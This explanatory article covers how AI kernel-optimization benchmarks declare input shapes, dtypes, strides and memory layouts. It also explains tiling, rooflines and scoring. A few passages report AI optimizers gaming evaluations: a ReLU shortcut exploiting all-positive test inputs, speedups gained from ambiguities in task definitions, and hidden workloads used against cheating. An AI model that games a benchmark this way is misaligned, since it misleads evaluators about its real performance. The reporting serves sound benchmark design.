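# Specifying the input domain for kernel-optimization tasks: fixed shapes, shape families and dynamic shapes

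## What a kernel is and why its speed depends on input shape

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator chip. An application starts on the computer's main processor and launches kernels on the GPU as needed. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, that all run the same code on different pieces of data, according to *Programming Model* in NVIDIA's CUDA manual. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. Writing a fast kernel can take a specialist weeks, and researchers have begun using AI systems to do it.

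In a kernel-optimization task, an AI system receives a correct program and must write a faster one that computes the same result. A kernel can be fast and correct on inputs of one size but slow or wrong on inputs of another. Whoever writes the task therefore has to specify which inputs count, and that choice affects both what the system writes and what its score means.

### The running example

Kernels work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A matrix is a tensor with two dimensions. The shape of a tensor is the list of its sizes along each dimension, and its dtype is the number format of its entries, such as BF16, which takes two bytes per number.

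In the matrix multiplication C = AB, A is usually said to have M rows and K columns, B to have K rows and N columns, and C to have M rows and N columns. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* follows this convention. Each of the M × N entries of C is a sum of K products, so computing C takes 2 × M × N × K operations, counting a multiplication and an addition as two. In a neural network, B often holds a layer's learned weights, so N and K are fixed for a given model. M is then the number of examples or tokens (fragments of words) that pass through the layer together, and it can change from one call to the next.

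A tensor's shape and dtype don't specify its layout in memory. For ordinary dense tensors, the strides describe that layout. PyTorch's documentation page *Tensor Attributes* describes a stride as the jump in memory from one element to the next along a given dimension. A 4096 × 4096 matrix stored row by row has strides (4096, 1), and its transpose has strides (1, 4096) over the same stored numbers. A kernel written for the first layout will multiply the wrong entries if it is given the second, and a shape check will not catch the mistake because both matrices have the same shape.

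### Tiles, rounds and idle processors

A GPU kernel computes C in rectangular tiles of, say, 128 × 128 entries. It assigns each tile to a thread block, a group of threads that can exchange data through fast on-chip memory. The hardware places each block on one of the GPU's processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. At each step along the K dimension, the block loads a slice of the 128 relevant rows of A and a slice of the 128 relevant columns of B, multiplies them, and adds the products to running totals. After the last slice, it writes the finished tile to memory, and the processor is free for another tile.

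Tiles let a block reuse the numbers it loads. For each position along K, a block computing a 128 × 128 tile loads 128 numbers from A and 128 from B and performs 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications, using each number 128 times. With a 64 × 64 tile, it uses each number only 64 times. NVIDIA accordingly ranks 256 × 128 as the most efficient of the common tile sizes in cuBLAS, its matrix library, and 64 × 64 as the least. The drawback of large tiles is that there are fewer of them to share among the GPU's processors.

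The number of tiles is ⌈M/128⌉ × ⌈N/128⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The SXM version of the H100 GPU has 132 streaming multiprocessors, according to NVIDIA (2022). Suppose each works on one tile at a time. With M = N = 4096, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 tiles, which the GPU processes in seven full rounds and an eighth round of 100 tiles. About 97% of the available places hold a tile, which is close to ideal. The PCIe version has 114 multiprocessors and needs nine rounds for the same matrix.

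When a model processes a single token, M is 1 while N stays at 4096. That leaves one row of 32 tiles, so 32 processors work and 100 are idle. Most of the work on those 32 is also wasted, because each tile has room for 128 rows and the matrix has one. The kernel can fill the other 127 rows with zeros and discard their results, but it still does the arithmetic for them.

Larger inputs can also have awkward sizes. At M = 512 there are 128 tiles, which fit in one round with four processors to spare. At M = 513 there are 160 tiles, so the last 28 need a second round and the kernel takes roughly twice as long. NVIDIA measured a similar jump on its older A100 chip, where the duration of a multiplication roughly doubled as N went from 1536 to 1544. NVIDIA calls each round a wave, and its *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a partly filled last wave as a tail effect, which matters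 less when there are more waves.

### The shortest time the hardware allows

Idle processors explain why one particular kernel is slow at M = 1. A different limit applies to every kernel. A GPU has to do the arithmetic, and it has to move the numbers between memory and processors. If the two overlap perfectly, the running time is the longer of the two. This gives the roofline, the shortest time the hardware allows:

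minimum time = max( operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth )

Multiplying an M × K matrix A by a K × N matrix B to produce C takes 2MNK operations. If the kernel reads A and B once and writes C once, it moves s × (MK + KN + MN) bytes, where s is the number of bytes per entry. The product is compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, and memory-bound when it takes less time.

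Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the Stanford group behind a widely used set of kernel tasks, estimates the minimum runtime of a matrix multiplication with M = N = K = 4096 in BF16 on an H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, which require 0.138 milliseconds at the GPU's peak of roughly 990 trillion per second. The memory traffic takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the operation is compute-bound. A measured time under 0.138 milliseconds therefore points to a measurement error or a kernel that skips work.

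With M = 1, the arithmetic shrinks by a factor of 4,096, but the GPU still has to read all of B. The arithmetic takes 0.03 microseconds and the memory traffic takes 10, so the minimum run time falls from 138.8 microseconds to 10, a factor of only 14. The arithmetic intensity, or the number of operations per byte moved, is about 1,365 for the large square product and just under 1 for the single row. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so with N = K = 4096 the product goes from memory-bound to compute-bound at around M = 345.

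The following figures give the results of the two calculations for the same weights at five values of M (N = K = 4096, BF16, 128 × 128 tiles, 132 processors).

| M | Tiles | Rounds | Share of tile capacity in use | Roofline (microseconds) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 0.2% | 10.0 | memory |
| 128 | 32 | 1 | 24% | 10.6 | memory |
| 512 | 128 | 1 | 97% | 17.4 | arithmetic |
| 513 | 160 | 2 | 49% | 17.4 | arithmetic |
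| 4096 | 1,024 | 8 | 97% | 138.8 | arithmetic |

Between M = 512 and M = 513, the roofline barely changes but the number of rounds doubles. This slowdown comes from the choice of tile, and a kernel with other tiles could avoid most of it. *DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a matrix-multiplication library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives an example. For M = 256 and N = 7168, tiles of 128 × 128 occupy only 112 of 132 processors. Narrowing the tiles to 112 columns raises that to 128. For M = 1, a kernel can also split the work along K, so that several blocks each compute part of the same sums and a final step adds the parts together. Splitting K into four would turn the 32 blocks into 128. At M = 4096 the processors are already busy and the extra step would only add overhead, so the best kernels for M = 1 and M = 4096 are different programs.

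The roofline leaves out the time to launch the kernel, the instructions that compute addresses, and the delays that appear when a GPU has too little work to hide them. These omissions matter most for small inputs.

### What a compiler can do with sizes it knows

Besides choosing tiles, a programmer can fit a kernel to a shape at the level of individual instructions, by writing M, N and K into the code as constants. The alternative is to leave them as variables that receive their values when the program calls the kernel. A size left as a variable is called a dynamic shape. Writing or compiling a kernel for exact sizes is called shape specialization, and it gives the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, several ways to optimize the kernel.

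The simplest concerns loops. If a loop's length is fixed at 64 at compile time, the compiler can write out the body 64 times and drop the counter and the test at the end of each pass. This is called unrolling, and it also lets the GPU overlap instructions from different passes. When unrolling makes every array index a constant, the compiler can give each value its own register, a small and very fast piece of storage that belongs to one thread. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this for a chain of five operations over 64 channels. The intermediate values stay in registers, whereas a loop of unknown length might have forced some of them into much slower memory. The gain can matter most on small inputs. Zhao and colleagues, who compile each kernel at run time with the matrix sizes as constants, call full unrolling very important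 for small shapes.

Known sizes also permit wide loads. A GPU thread can fetch four 32-bit numbers in one instruction, but only from an address that is a multiple of 16 bytes. If the first row of a matrix starts at such an address and each row has 4,096 32-bit entries, every other row does too. With 4,097 entries, three rows out of four do not, and the kernel has to fetch fewer numbers per instruction.

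Finally, the input shape determines whether a kernel needs boundary checks. The sample kernel in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* adds two vectors, and it checks that each element's index is smaller than the vector's length before accessing the element. This prevents out-of-bounds memory access when the length is not a multiple of the block size. A 4096 × 4096 matrix divides evenly into 128 × 128 tiles, so a compiler or programmer who knows these sizes can remove the check.

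All of this rests on assumptions that nothing in the specialized code needs to verify. The GPT-5.5 kernel with its 64 channels would skip the 65th without any error message. The standard protection is a guard, a check that the input fits the specialized code, together with a fallback, the general code that runs when it does not:

```
def matmul(A, B):
    if sizes(A, B) == (4096, 4096, 4096) \
       and both_bf16(A, B) and both_row_by_row(A, B):   # guard
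        return matmul_4096(A, B)                        # specialized
    return matmul_any(A, B)                             # fallback
```

With more than one specialized kernel, the program has to choose among them at run time, which is dispatch:

```
def matmul(A, B):
    if not (both_bf16(A, B) and both_row_by_row(A, B)):
        return matmul_any(A, B)     # fallback
    if rows(A) <= 16:
        return matmul_few_rows(A, B)
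    if rows(A) % 128 == 0 and columns(A) % 128 == 0 \
       and columns(B) % 128 == 0:
        return matmul_no_edges(A, B)
    return matmul_any(A, B)         # fallback
```

Ordinary software constantly dispatches by shape. When PyTorch passes a multiplication to cuBLAS, the library uses a rule to pick the tile size predicted to be fastest for those dimensions. According to PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes Core Concepts* (2025), its compiler assumes static shapes by default and attaches guards to the code it produces. If a later input breaks a guard, the compiler runs again, so recompilation serves as the fallback. AI systems write dispatchers too. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that a group of AI agents produced for a task with 16 input shapes. The solution looks up M in a table of library settings tested beforehand, uses the entry if the library accepts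 it, and otherwise uses the library's general recommendation.

### How a kernel task is scored

In a typical task, the AI system is given a reference program, usually a few lines of PyTorch, and must write a replacement. The evaluator runs both on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs match within a tolerance. The tolerance is needed because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums, and a new tiling changes the order. The first release of KernelBench allowed differences of up to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues use 0.001 for 32-bit numbers, based on an estimate that a sum over a million terms has an expected error of about 0.0001 and that chains of such sums can have several times that error.

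A stricter tolerance can raise the average speedup even when the kernels are no faster. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the check rejected correct kernels with long sums, which happened to be the slow ones.

If the outputs agree, the evaluator times both programs over repeated runs and computes the speedup, the running time of the baseline divided by that of the new kernel on the same input. A value of 2 means half the time. *ConCuR* (2025), a paper on training models to write kernels, states the usual rule compactly:

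speedup = (T_reference ÷ T_kernel) × 1[correct]

The last factor is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for an incorrect one, so an incorrect kernel scores zero regardless of its speed.

Every quantity in that formula depends on the inputs the evaluator chooses. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of the original tasks in its benchmark finished in microseconds on an H100. When a task is that short, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. The lab therefore enlarged the tensors. The running time of its test of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, which made launch time a much smaller share of the measurement.

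### Which inputs count, and who decides

A configuration is one concrete choice of sizes and other parameters, such as M = 1 and N = K = 4096 in BF16. A task's input domain is the set of shapes, dtypes, layouts and strides for which it requires a correct result. The domain may contain a single shape or a shape family, such as N = K = 4096 with M from 1 to 8192. An optimizer that knows the domain is one square matrix shape can delete the boundary checks and ignore M = 1. Given the whole family, it has to write a dispatcher or accept a compromise across shapes. If the task doesn't state the domain, the optimizer has to guess, and a kernel may pass or fail based on tests its author couldn't foresee.

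There are three views on who or what should determine the inputs a kernel is optimized for. The first is that the benchmark's designers should choose them. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attaches exact inputs to every task because the best kernel depends on the size and data type of the tensors. The second view is that the operator's definition should determine the inputs, and the third is that the people who run the finished models should choose them.

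- The declared shape is the whole requirement. Zhang and colleagues argue that specialization is how hand-written kernels beat general libraries, and that tests on other shapes would penalize it.
- A kernel must also work on shapes it was not shown. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for a language in which to specify kernels, treats a kernel as a claim to implement its operator over a full class of shapes, and calls for tests on shapes held back from the optimizer.
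- The shapes should come from real use, as in *DeepGEMM*, where Zhao and colleagues test the matrix sizes that can occur when DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models answer requests.

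## How kernel benchmarks declare the shapes a kernel must handle

A benchmark has to state its input domain, usually in a few lines of code or a short data file that the AI system reads along with the reference program. The narrowest declarations give a single size for each tensor. Wider ones list several sizes, mark some dimensions as variable, or require an operator that works over a range of sizes.

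### One size per task

A task in KernelBench is a short Python file. It contains a class called Model, whose forward function performs the computation, and two functions that supply its data. The function get_init_inputs() returns the arguments for constructing the model, such as a layer's number of channels, and get_inputs() returns the tensors to run it on. In this format, the multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices looks roughly like this:

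```python
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return torch.matmul(A, B)

M = N = K = 4096

def get_inputs():
    return [torch.randn(M, K), torch.randn(K, N)]

def get_init_inputs():
    return []      # matrix multiplication has no settings
```

The system returns a class called ModelNew that performs the same computation. Ouyang and colleagues use this pattern for all 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole network architectures. The evaluator checks each kernel on five sets of random numbers, all with the same shape.

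The function get_inputs() specifies both the input sizes and how the test values are generated. Zhang and colleagues note that the prompt includes this function, so the system can see how the evaluator draws those values. If they are all positive, a kernel for ReLU can return its input unchanged and pass. Zhang and colleagues reject that shortcut because the kernel would be wrong on other valid inputs, but they accept a kernel that relies on the sizes. The size and the distribution appear in the same expression, torch.randn(M, K), and nothing in the file indicates that the size is guaranteed while the distribution is only a way of generating test data. A reader has to know that already.

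For version 0.1, Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the tensors from the first release, aiming for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100 for every task in the first two levels, which hold single operations and short sequences of operations. It also shrank tasks that took longer than 15 milliseconds. The running time rose from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds for multiplying two square matrices, from 0.104 to 8.47 for a batch of matrix multiplications, and from 0.0148 to 5.41 for a sum reduction, which adds up entries along a dimension.

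The lab thus chose sizes that are easy to time. This makes the measurements cleaner, but those two levels now include few small inputs, for which launch time is a real part of the runtime. A task can also keep its name while its configuration changes, so a speedup on version 0.1 is not directly comparable with one on the original release.

The file does not specify what a kernel should do at any other size. A kernel's score does not depend on whether it returns correct results at 4095, for example.

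### Several fixed sizes for one computation

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeKernelBench*, keep this format but take the sizes out of the program. Their benchmark covers edge devices, meaning phones, robots and other hardware that runs models locally. Each task consists of a PyTorch template with blanks for its dimensions and a static shape profile that fills them in. Profiles for two applications of the running example might read as follows (the field names are the benchmark's, the values are made up):

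```
# application 1
matmul:
    DIMENSION_0: 1         # M
    DIMENSION_1: 4096      # N and K
    scenario_note: one token at a time

# application 2
matmul:
    DIMENSION_0: 512
    DIMENSION_1: 4096
    scenario_note: a prompt of 512 tokens
```

Once the profile has supplied the missing values, the system receives an ordinary fixed-shape task. Zheng and colleagues converted any source program that used dynamic shapes to static form.

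The 331 tasks become 650 instances in three application areas, each with its own hardware. The 204 instances for mobile and personal devices run on a phone's CPU, the 218 for robotics on an NVIDIA Jetson board, and the 228 for smart connected devices on a board with a Mali GPU. A kernel written for the robotics profile therefore never has to run with the mobile one, so the extra profiles broaden the benchmark without adding to what any single kernel must handle.

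Tying the profiles to hardware also makes some results harder to interpret. On the simplest tasks, the highest share of correct programs from any model was 94.5% on the phone, 79.6% on the Jetson and 73.5% on the Mali GPU. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of dividing work among GPU threads. That is plausible, but the sizes changed along with the hardware, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

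The profiles include sizes far smaller than KernelBench's. Zheng and colleagues calibrated their baseline on workloads that include multiplying a 4 × 128 matrix by a 128 × 8 matrix. That product takes about 8,000 operations, compared with 137 billion for KernelBench's 4096 × 4096 matrices.

### Constant and variable axes

Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *FlashInfer-Bench*, built the difference between fixed weight sizes and a changing number of tokens into the declaration. Their benchmark covers the kernels that language models use when they answer requests. A file called a definition lists the axes, or dimensions, of all the tensors. It marks each axis as const, with a value fixed at compile time, or var, with a value that changes between test cases. FlashInfer-Bench's documentation includes a definition of a multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. In condensed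 form, it specifies:

```
gemm_n_4096_k_4096
    M            var
    N            const, 4096
    K            const, 4096
    A (input)    M × K, float16
    B (input)    N × K, float16
    C (output)   M × N, float16
    reference    a Python function, run(A, B)
```

GEMM stands for general matrix multiplication. Here B has N rows and K columns, the reverse of the earlier convention, and the reference program multiplies A by the transpose of B.

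The definition describes a shape family. A second file, the workload, picks one configuration from it by assigning a number to every var axis. The example in FlashInfer-Bench's workload documentation sets M to 1024 and fills both matrices with random numbers. A workload can also specify a single number as an input or load a saved tensor. Xing and colleagues save the full tensor when its values affect speed or correctness, such as the probabilities in a kernel that picks a model's next token.

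The evaluator times each workload separately and stores the result with the configuration. In one published record, a kernel by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 takes 0.0230 milliseconds at M = 6, N = 128 and K = 2048. The reference takes 0.0252 milliseconds, so the speedup is 1.10 at that value of M. The record does not show the speedup at other values.

#### When a new size needs a new definition

Two kernel calls share a definition only if they have the same inputs, outputs and reference program, the same axes in the same roles, and the same value for every const axis. A new value of M is therefore another workload under the same definition, while a new value of N or K requires a new definition. The multiplication with N = 128 and K = 2048, which comes from a different language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has its own definition. A definition's name usually includes its constants. For example, FlashInfer's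 *fi_trace*, which generates definitions automatically, uses the name rmsnorm_h7168 for a normalization over vectors of 7,168 numbers.

Xing and colleagues report 41 definitions across eight types of kernel, with 1,600 workloads. This averages 39 workloads per definition, though elsewhere in the paper they give a figure of about 50. They collected the workloads by running three language models on recorded chatbot prompts and then thinning out similar cases.

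They prefer specific definitions, ideally down to one call in one layer of one model. Known sizes let an optimizer tune a kernel as fully as possible, and specific definitions let the software that runs the model match kernels to calls unambiguously. They also ban optional inputs and switches that change what a kernel does, and write a separate definition when the behavior has to differ.

The drawback is that results don't carry over from one definition to another. A model with a different layer width needs new definitions for many of the same operations, and a kernel's results at N = K = 4096 are no evidence of how it performs at N = K = 5120. An optimizer that produced one good general kernel would have to submit it under each definition to show that the kernel was general.

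#### Sizes that depend on each other

Some variable axes are constrained. In attention, a language model compares the token it is processing with stored data about earlier tokens. The software that runs the model keeps this data in pages, and each request has a list of its pages. One attention definition fixes the page size at one token, and also fixes the number and length of the vectors that the kernel compares. The number of requests, the number of pages and the lengths of two index lists are variable.

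The first list marks where each request's entries begin and end in the second. Suppose there are three requests with 5, 2 and 7 earlier tokens. The markers are then 0, 5, 7 and 14. There is always one more marker than there are requests, and the last marker equals the length of the second list. The definition includes both rules as constraints:

```
len_indptr == batch_size + 1
num_kv_indices == kv_indptr[-1].item()
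```

The second constraint relates a size to a value stored in a tensor, so a rule about shapes alone could not express it. Without the constraints, a test generator that chose the four variable sizes independently would produce mostly invalid inputs, and even a correct kernel could fail on them.

#### What the kernel may refuse

The reference program for this attention kernel first checks the constants and stops with an error if any of them differs. Some AI-written kernels do the same. For the multiplication with N = K = 4096, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a kernel that raises an error at any other N or K. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a version with an equivalent check, which calls NVIDIA's cuBLAS library to do the multiplication.

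A system may not use a constant even when it is allowed to rely on it. GPT-5's kernel takes N and K as variables and checks its loads against them, although both are fixed at 4096. These checks never exclude anything, because 4096 is a multiple of every tile size the kernel uses along those axes. The kernel does adapt to M, trying four tile settings for each value and keeping the fastest.

The definition sets no limits on M. Taken literally, it covers both M = 1 and M = 10,000,000, and only the workloads show which values matter. In the experiments by Xing and colleagues, the AI system first receives the definition and then the records of its own test runs, from which it can learn some of the values of M. Their public leaderboard uses hidden workloads as one of its defenses against cheating, so a kernel could be tested there on a value of M that the definition allows but the kernel's author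 had no particular reason to expect.

#### Later benchmarks with the same scheme

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) applies an extended version of this format to 235 problems from 124 AI models. It adds a third type of axis, expr, for a size computed from other sizes. For example, a layer's width might be the number of attention heads times the length of each head's vectors. Declaring the width as an expression prevents a workload from giving it a value inconsistent with the other sizes.

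Most of the problems have about 16 workloads, typically with batch sizes from 1 to 64 and sequence lengths from 128 to 8,192 tokens. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates a roofline for each workload, gives the total as 3,957 workloads. Each workload has its own error tolerance. For 78 of the problems, Lin and colleagues had to supply code to generate the inputs, because random numbers in a tensor of the right shape would not form a valid page list or attention mask.

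Even this much detail left some problems ambiguous. Before the release, Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimizer on every candidate problem and removed those where it reached high speedups by exploiting ambiguities in the definition instead of writing a faster kernel. A benchmark's designers can find such ambiguities by reading the definitions, but an optimizer that gains from exploiting them probably searches more thoroughly.

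*KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of kernel optimization on changing hardware, also uses const and var axes, but it splits the writing of a task into two steps. An AI agent first writes the definition without concrete tensor sizes. The agent is instructed to ask for clarification if the request does not specify which axes are constant and which vary. The second step adds the workloads.

For kernels from ncnn and llama.cpp, two libraries that run neural networks, the benchmark takes sizes from actual model runs, including runs of two image models at 11 input resolutions. It keeps about 20 sizes per kernel. Two other collections have no model to run, so the agent proposes sizes and people approve them. Those workloads combine small edge cases, which test correctness, with large sizes, which test speed. KernelBench has to use the same size for both. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*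 (2026) presents a benchmark that takes its problems from live service traffic.

### Operators tested over a range of sizes

In all these formats, the tester writes down at least some exact sizes. In *AKG Kernel Agent*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that gives most operators both a static test with fixed dimensions and a dynamic test with dimensions "drawn from realistic ranges". They built it for a system of AI agents, developed mainly at Huawei, that writes kernels for several kinds of chip. The benchmark has 198 operators for dynamic shapes and 214 for static ones, though it is often described as having 200.

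Their argument for dynamic tests is that kernels often contain hidden assumptions, such as a dimension being a multiple of the tile size or a batch having some minimum size. A kernel with such an assumption can pass a static test and then fail in deployment.

The system did slightly better on the dynamic tests than on the static ones, though one might expect the dynamic tests to be harder. With four attempts per operator on NVIDIA GPUs, it produced at least one correct kernel for 90.9% of the dynamic operators and 87.4% of the static ones. On Huawei's Ascend chips, the figures were 85.4% and 82.2%.

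The two sets contain different mixes of operators, however. The static set has 22 matrix multiplications, on which the system often failed, and the dynamic set has 11. In categories with equal numbers of operators, neither set had consistently higher rates. On NVIDIA GPUs, the dynamic tests gave a higher rate for normalization (92.6% against 81.5%) but a lower rate for indexing (57.1% against 85.7%), which has only seven operators. Du and colleagues do not list the size ranges, so it is hard to judge how demanding the dynamic tests were. If most of the sizes happened to be multiples of common tile sizes, the tests would miss the assumptions they were meant to catch.

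The choice of operators also affects the overall success rate. A report that the project published in September 2025 under the name AIKG lists 200 operators with dynamic shapes and a success rate of 80.5% on Ascend. These include 13 attention operators, all of which failed, and no plain matrix multiplications. The paper's benchmark has 11 matrix multiplications and no attention category. The other seven categories have the same numbers of operators and the same success rates in both, so the rise from 80.5% to 85.4% comes entirely from replacing attention with matrix multiplication. This matters for a benchmark of dynamic shapes because the sizes in attention vary a great deal in use, with both the number and the length of requests.

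The dynamic-shape results cover only correctness. Du and colleagues measured speed on KernelBench's single operations, which have fixed shapes, so their speedups don't show how fast the kernels run when the sizes change.

*KernelGenBench* (2026) specifies a grid of test shapes and strides for each category of operator. A kernel passes only if it is correct in all 18 test cases. Some shapes are as small as (1, 2), which exposes kernels with high launch overhead. Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged its tensors to keep this overhead out of the measurement. Both choices are defensible, since the lab wanted to compare the quality of the computation itself, while a user who makes many small calls incurs this overhead on every launch.

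BackendBench has perhaps the widest domain, because it aims to produce kernels that PyTorch could adopt for its own operators. According to Lin and colleagues, it combines OpInfo, PyTorch's test suites for operators, with tensor shapes recorded from models on Hugging Face. It covers 271 operators for correctness and 124 for speed. PyTorch users can call an operator with any shape it supports, so a kernel that did not handle an unusual but valid shape would be of little use for this purpose.

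### The declarations side by side

Suppose a kernel is fast and correct at M = N = K = 4096. KernelBench does not require it to work at M = 4095, because that configuration is not part of the task. FlashInfer-Bench's definition requires it to handle M = 4095 but not K = 4095. A dynamic test like those of Du and colleagues might require both, depending on the range.

The following table compares five of the benchmarks. "Not stated" lists what an optimizer would have to guess from the declaration.

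| Benchmark | Fixed sizes | Varying sizes | What the AI system sees | What the evaluator times | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | All | None | Reference program with exact sizes | The one declared configuration | Whether a kernel may reject other sizes or return wrong results for them |
| EdgeKernelBench | All, set separately for each application | None within an instance | Reference program with exact sizes, description of the device | The instance's one configuration | Whether a kernel should also work with another application's profile |
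| FlashInfer-Bench | Const axes, such as N and K | Var axes, such as M | Definition, then records of its own test runs | Each workload, about 40 per definition | The smallest and largest M; whether a kernel may reject extreme values |
| SOL-ExecBench | Const axes | Var axes, and expr axes that follow from them | Definition, reference program, published workloads | Each workload, usually about 16 per problem | Whether a kernel must handle sizes between or beyond the published workloads |
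| AKG, dynamic tests | Not listed | Dimensions within "realistic ranges" | Reference program | Nothing; the reported results cover correctness only | The ranges, the sizes drawn from them, and whether a kernel may reject sizes outside them |

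## Stating dtypes, memory layouts and strides

A KernelBench file that creates its input with torch.randn(M, K) fixes the data type and memory layout as well as the two sizes, although neither is written in the file. The numbers are in 32-bit floating point (FP32) and are stored row by row without gaps. A kernel can depend on both properties, but a user's tensor of the same shape can have a different data type or layout.

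### Two matrices in the same memory

Take a 4 × 6 matrix X that holds the numbers 0 to 23, stored by rows:

```
 0  1  2  3  4  5
 6  7  8  9 10 11
12 13 14 15 16 17
18 19 20 21 22 23
```

The 4 × 6 tensor X has strides (6, 1), so the entry in row i and column j is at position 6i + j, counting from zero. Transposing X in PyTorch returns a view, a second tensor over the same memory, with shape 6 × 4 and strides (1, 6). The entry in row i and column j of the view is at position i + 6j.

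Now suppose a kernel assumes that every matrix is contiguous, meaning that its rows follow one another without gaps, and works out positions from the shape alone. For X it uses 6i + j, which is correct. The transpose has four columns, so there it uses 4i + j:

```
         correct entries     entries the kernel reads
row 0     0  6 12 18          0  1  2  3
row 1     1  7 13 19          4  5  6  7
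row 5     5 11 17 23         20 21 22 23
```

Only the first and last of the 24 entries are right. All the positions lie inside the tensor's memory, so no out-of-bounds error occurs.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, point out that a textbook matrix multiplication in CUDA assumes a particular memory layout for all three of its matrices. The function receives only three sizes and three memory addresses, so it cannot detect a different layout. A kernel that also takes the strides as arguments can handle both a matrix and its transpose, though perhaps not equally fast. GPUs fetch memory in blocks of consecutive bytes, so when neighboring threads read numbers thousands of positions apart, most of each block is wasted.

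The task also needs to state the output's layout. A ReLU kernel can process the stored numbers in memory order, whatever the input's strides, if its output has the same strides. If the task requires a contiguous output, the same kernel produces the wrong result for a transposed input.

### Alignment and padding

A 16-byte load needs an aligned address, so whether a kernel can use such loads throughout a matrix depends on the matrix's starting address and row stride.

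Each row of a 4096 × 4100 FP32 matrix takes 16,400 bytes, a multiple of 16, so if the first row is 16-byte aligned, all of them are. A view of columns 0 to 4095 keeps that alignment. A view of columns 1 to 4096 has the same shape and strides, but every row starts four bytes past an aligned address. The dtype also matters, because in BF16 a row takes 8,200 bytes, which is not a multiple of 16, so every second row is misaligned even in the first view.

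Programmers often pad the end of each row with unused entries to get the alignment they want. For example, a matrix with 4,097 columns in FP32 can have rows that start 4,100 entries apart, which increases memory use by less than 0.1%. Its strides are then (4100, 1), and a kernel that assumes there is no padding computes the wrong addresses from the second row on.

Padding values matter if a kernel reads them. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for the mean of exponentials that filled the missing entries at the edge of a block with zeros before applying the exponential. Since exp(0) = 1, each missing entry added one to the sum.

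Alignment rules also differ between chips. On an NVIDIA GPU, a misaligned 16-byte load causes an error, but a kernel can use narrower loads instead. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that loads and stores on Meta's MTIA accelerator fail unless they are 32-byte aligned. A layout that is only slow on one chip may therefore be invalid on another.

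### Ragged and paged layouts

Software that serves language models batches requests of different lengths. The simplest layout pads each request to the length of the longest. The three requests in the earlier example, with 5, 2 and 7 tokens, then take 3 × 7 = 21 places for 14 tokens. A ragged layout stores the tokens end to end in 14 places and uses that example's markers, 0, 5, 7 and 14, to locate the requests. No single stride leads from one request to the next, so the kernel has to look up where each one starts.

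In a paged layout with four tokens per page, the three requests need 2, 1 and 2 pages, and a table records which ones:

```
request 0:   pages 3, 0
request 1:   page  4
request 2:   pages 1, 2
```

To find token t of a request, the kernel divides t by 4. The integer quotient is the index into the request's list of pages, and the remainder is the position within the page. For request 0, token 3 is the last entry of page 3, and token 4 is the first entry of page 0. When a request grows, the server can give it any free page without moving the existing data.

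It is easy to write a bad test for these layouts. If the test generator assigns pages in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, a kernel that ignores the table and reads the pages in sequence will pass. The task should specify that pages can come in any order, whether requests can share them, and what the unused slots at the end of a page contain.

Such operators matter in production. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* presents Atrex-Bench, which weights operators by their share of GPU time in Alibaba's services. Attention over a paged cache and an operator that writes to the cache each have a weight of 4.0%, which puts both in the benchmark's top ten.

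### Storage format and internal precision

A tensor's dtype describes how its numbers are stored, but not the precision in which a kernel multiplies and adds them, which can greatly change the result. For example, a kernel might sum 4,096 ones, with both inputs and output in BF16. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If the kernel keeps its running total in BF16, the total stops increasing at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If it keeps the total in FP32, the total reaches 4,096, which BF16 can store exactly.

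*Kernel Contracts* likewise argues that the phrase "supports FP8" is ambiguous. FP8 has two common formats, and a kernel might accumulate in 16 or 32 bits and return its output in FP8 or BF16. The paper lists four kernels that all fit the description but produce results that agree only to within about 0.01.

TF32 has been the most important case for benchmarks so far. In this mode, NVIDIA GPUs multiply FP32 matrices on their Tensor Cores, which are units built for matrix arithmetic. The hardware rounds each input's fraction from 23 bits to 10, multiplies the rounded inputs, and adds the products in FP32. The tensors in memory are still FP32, so a dtype check does not detect TF32. A PyTorch setting turns on TF32, which can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster.

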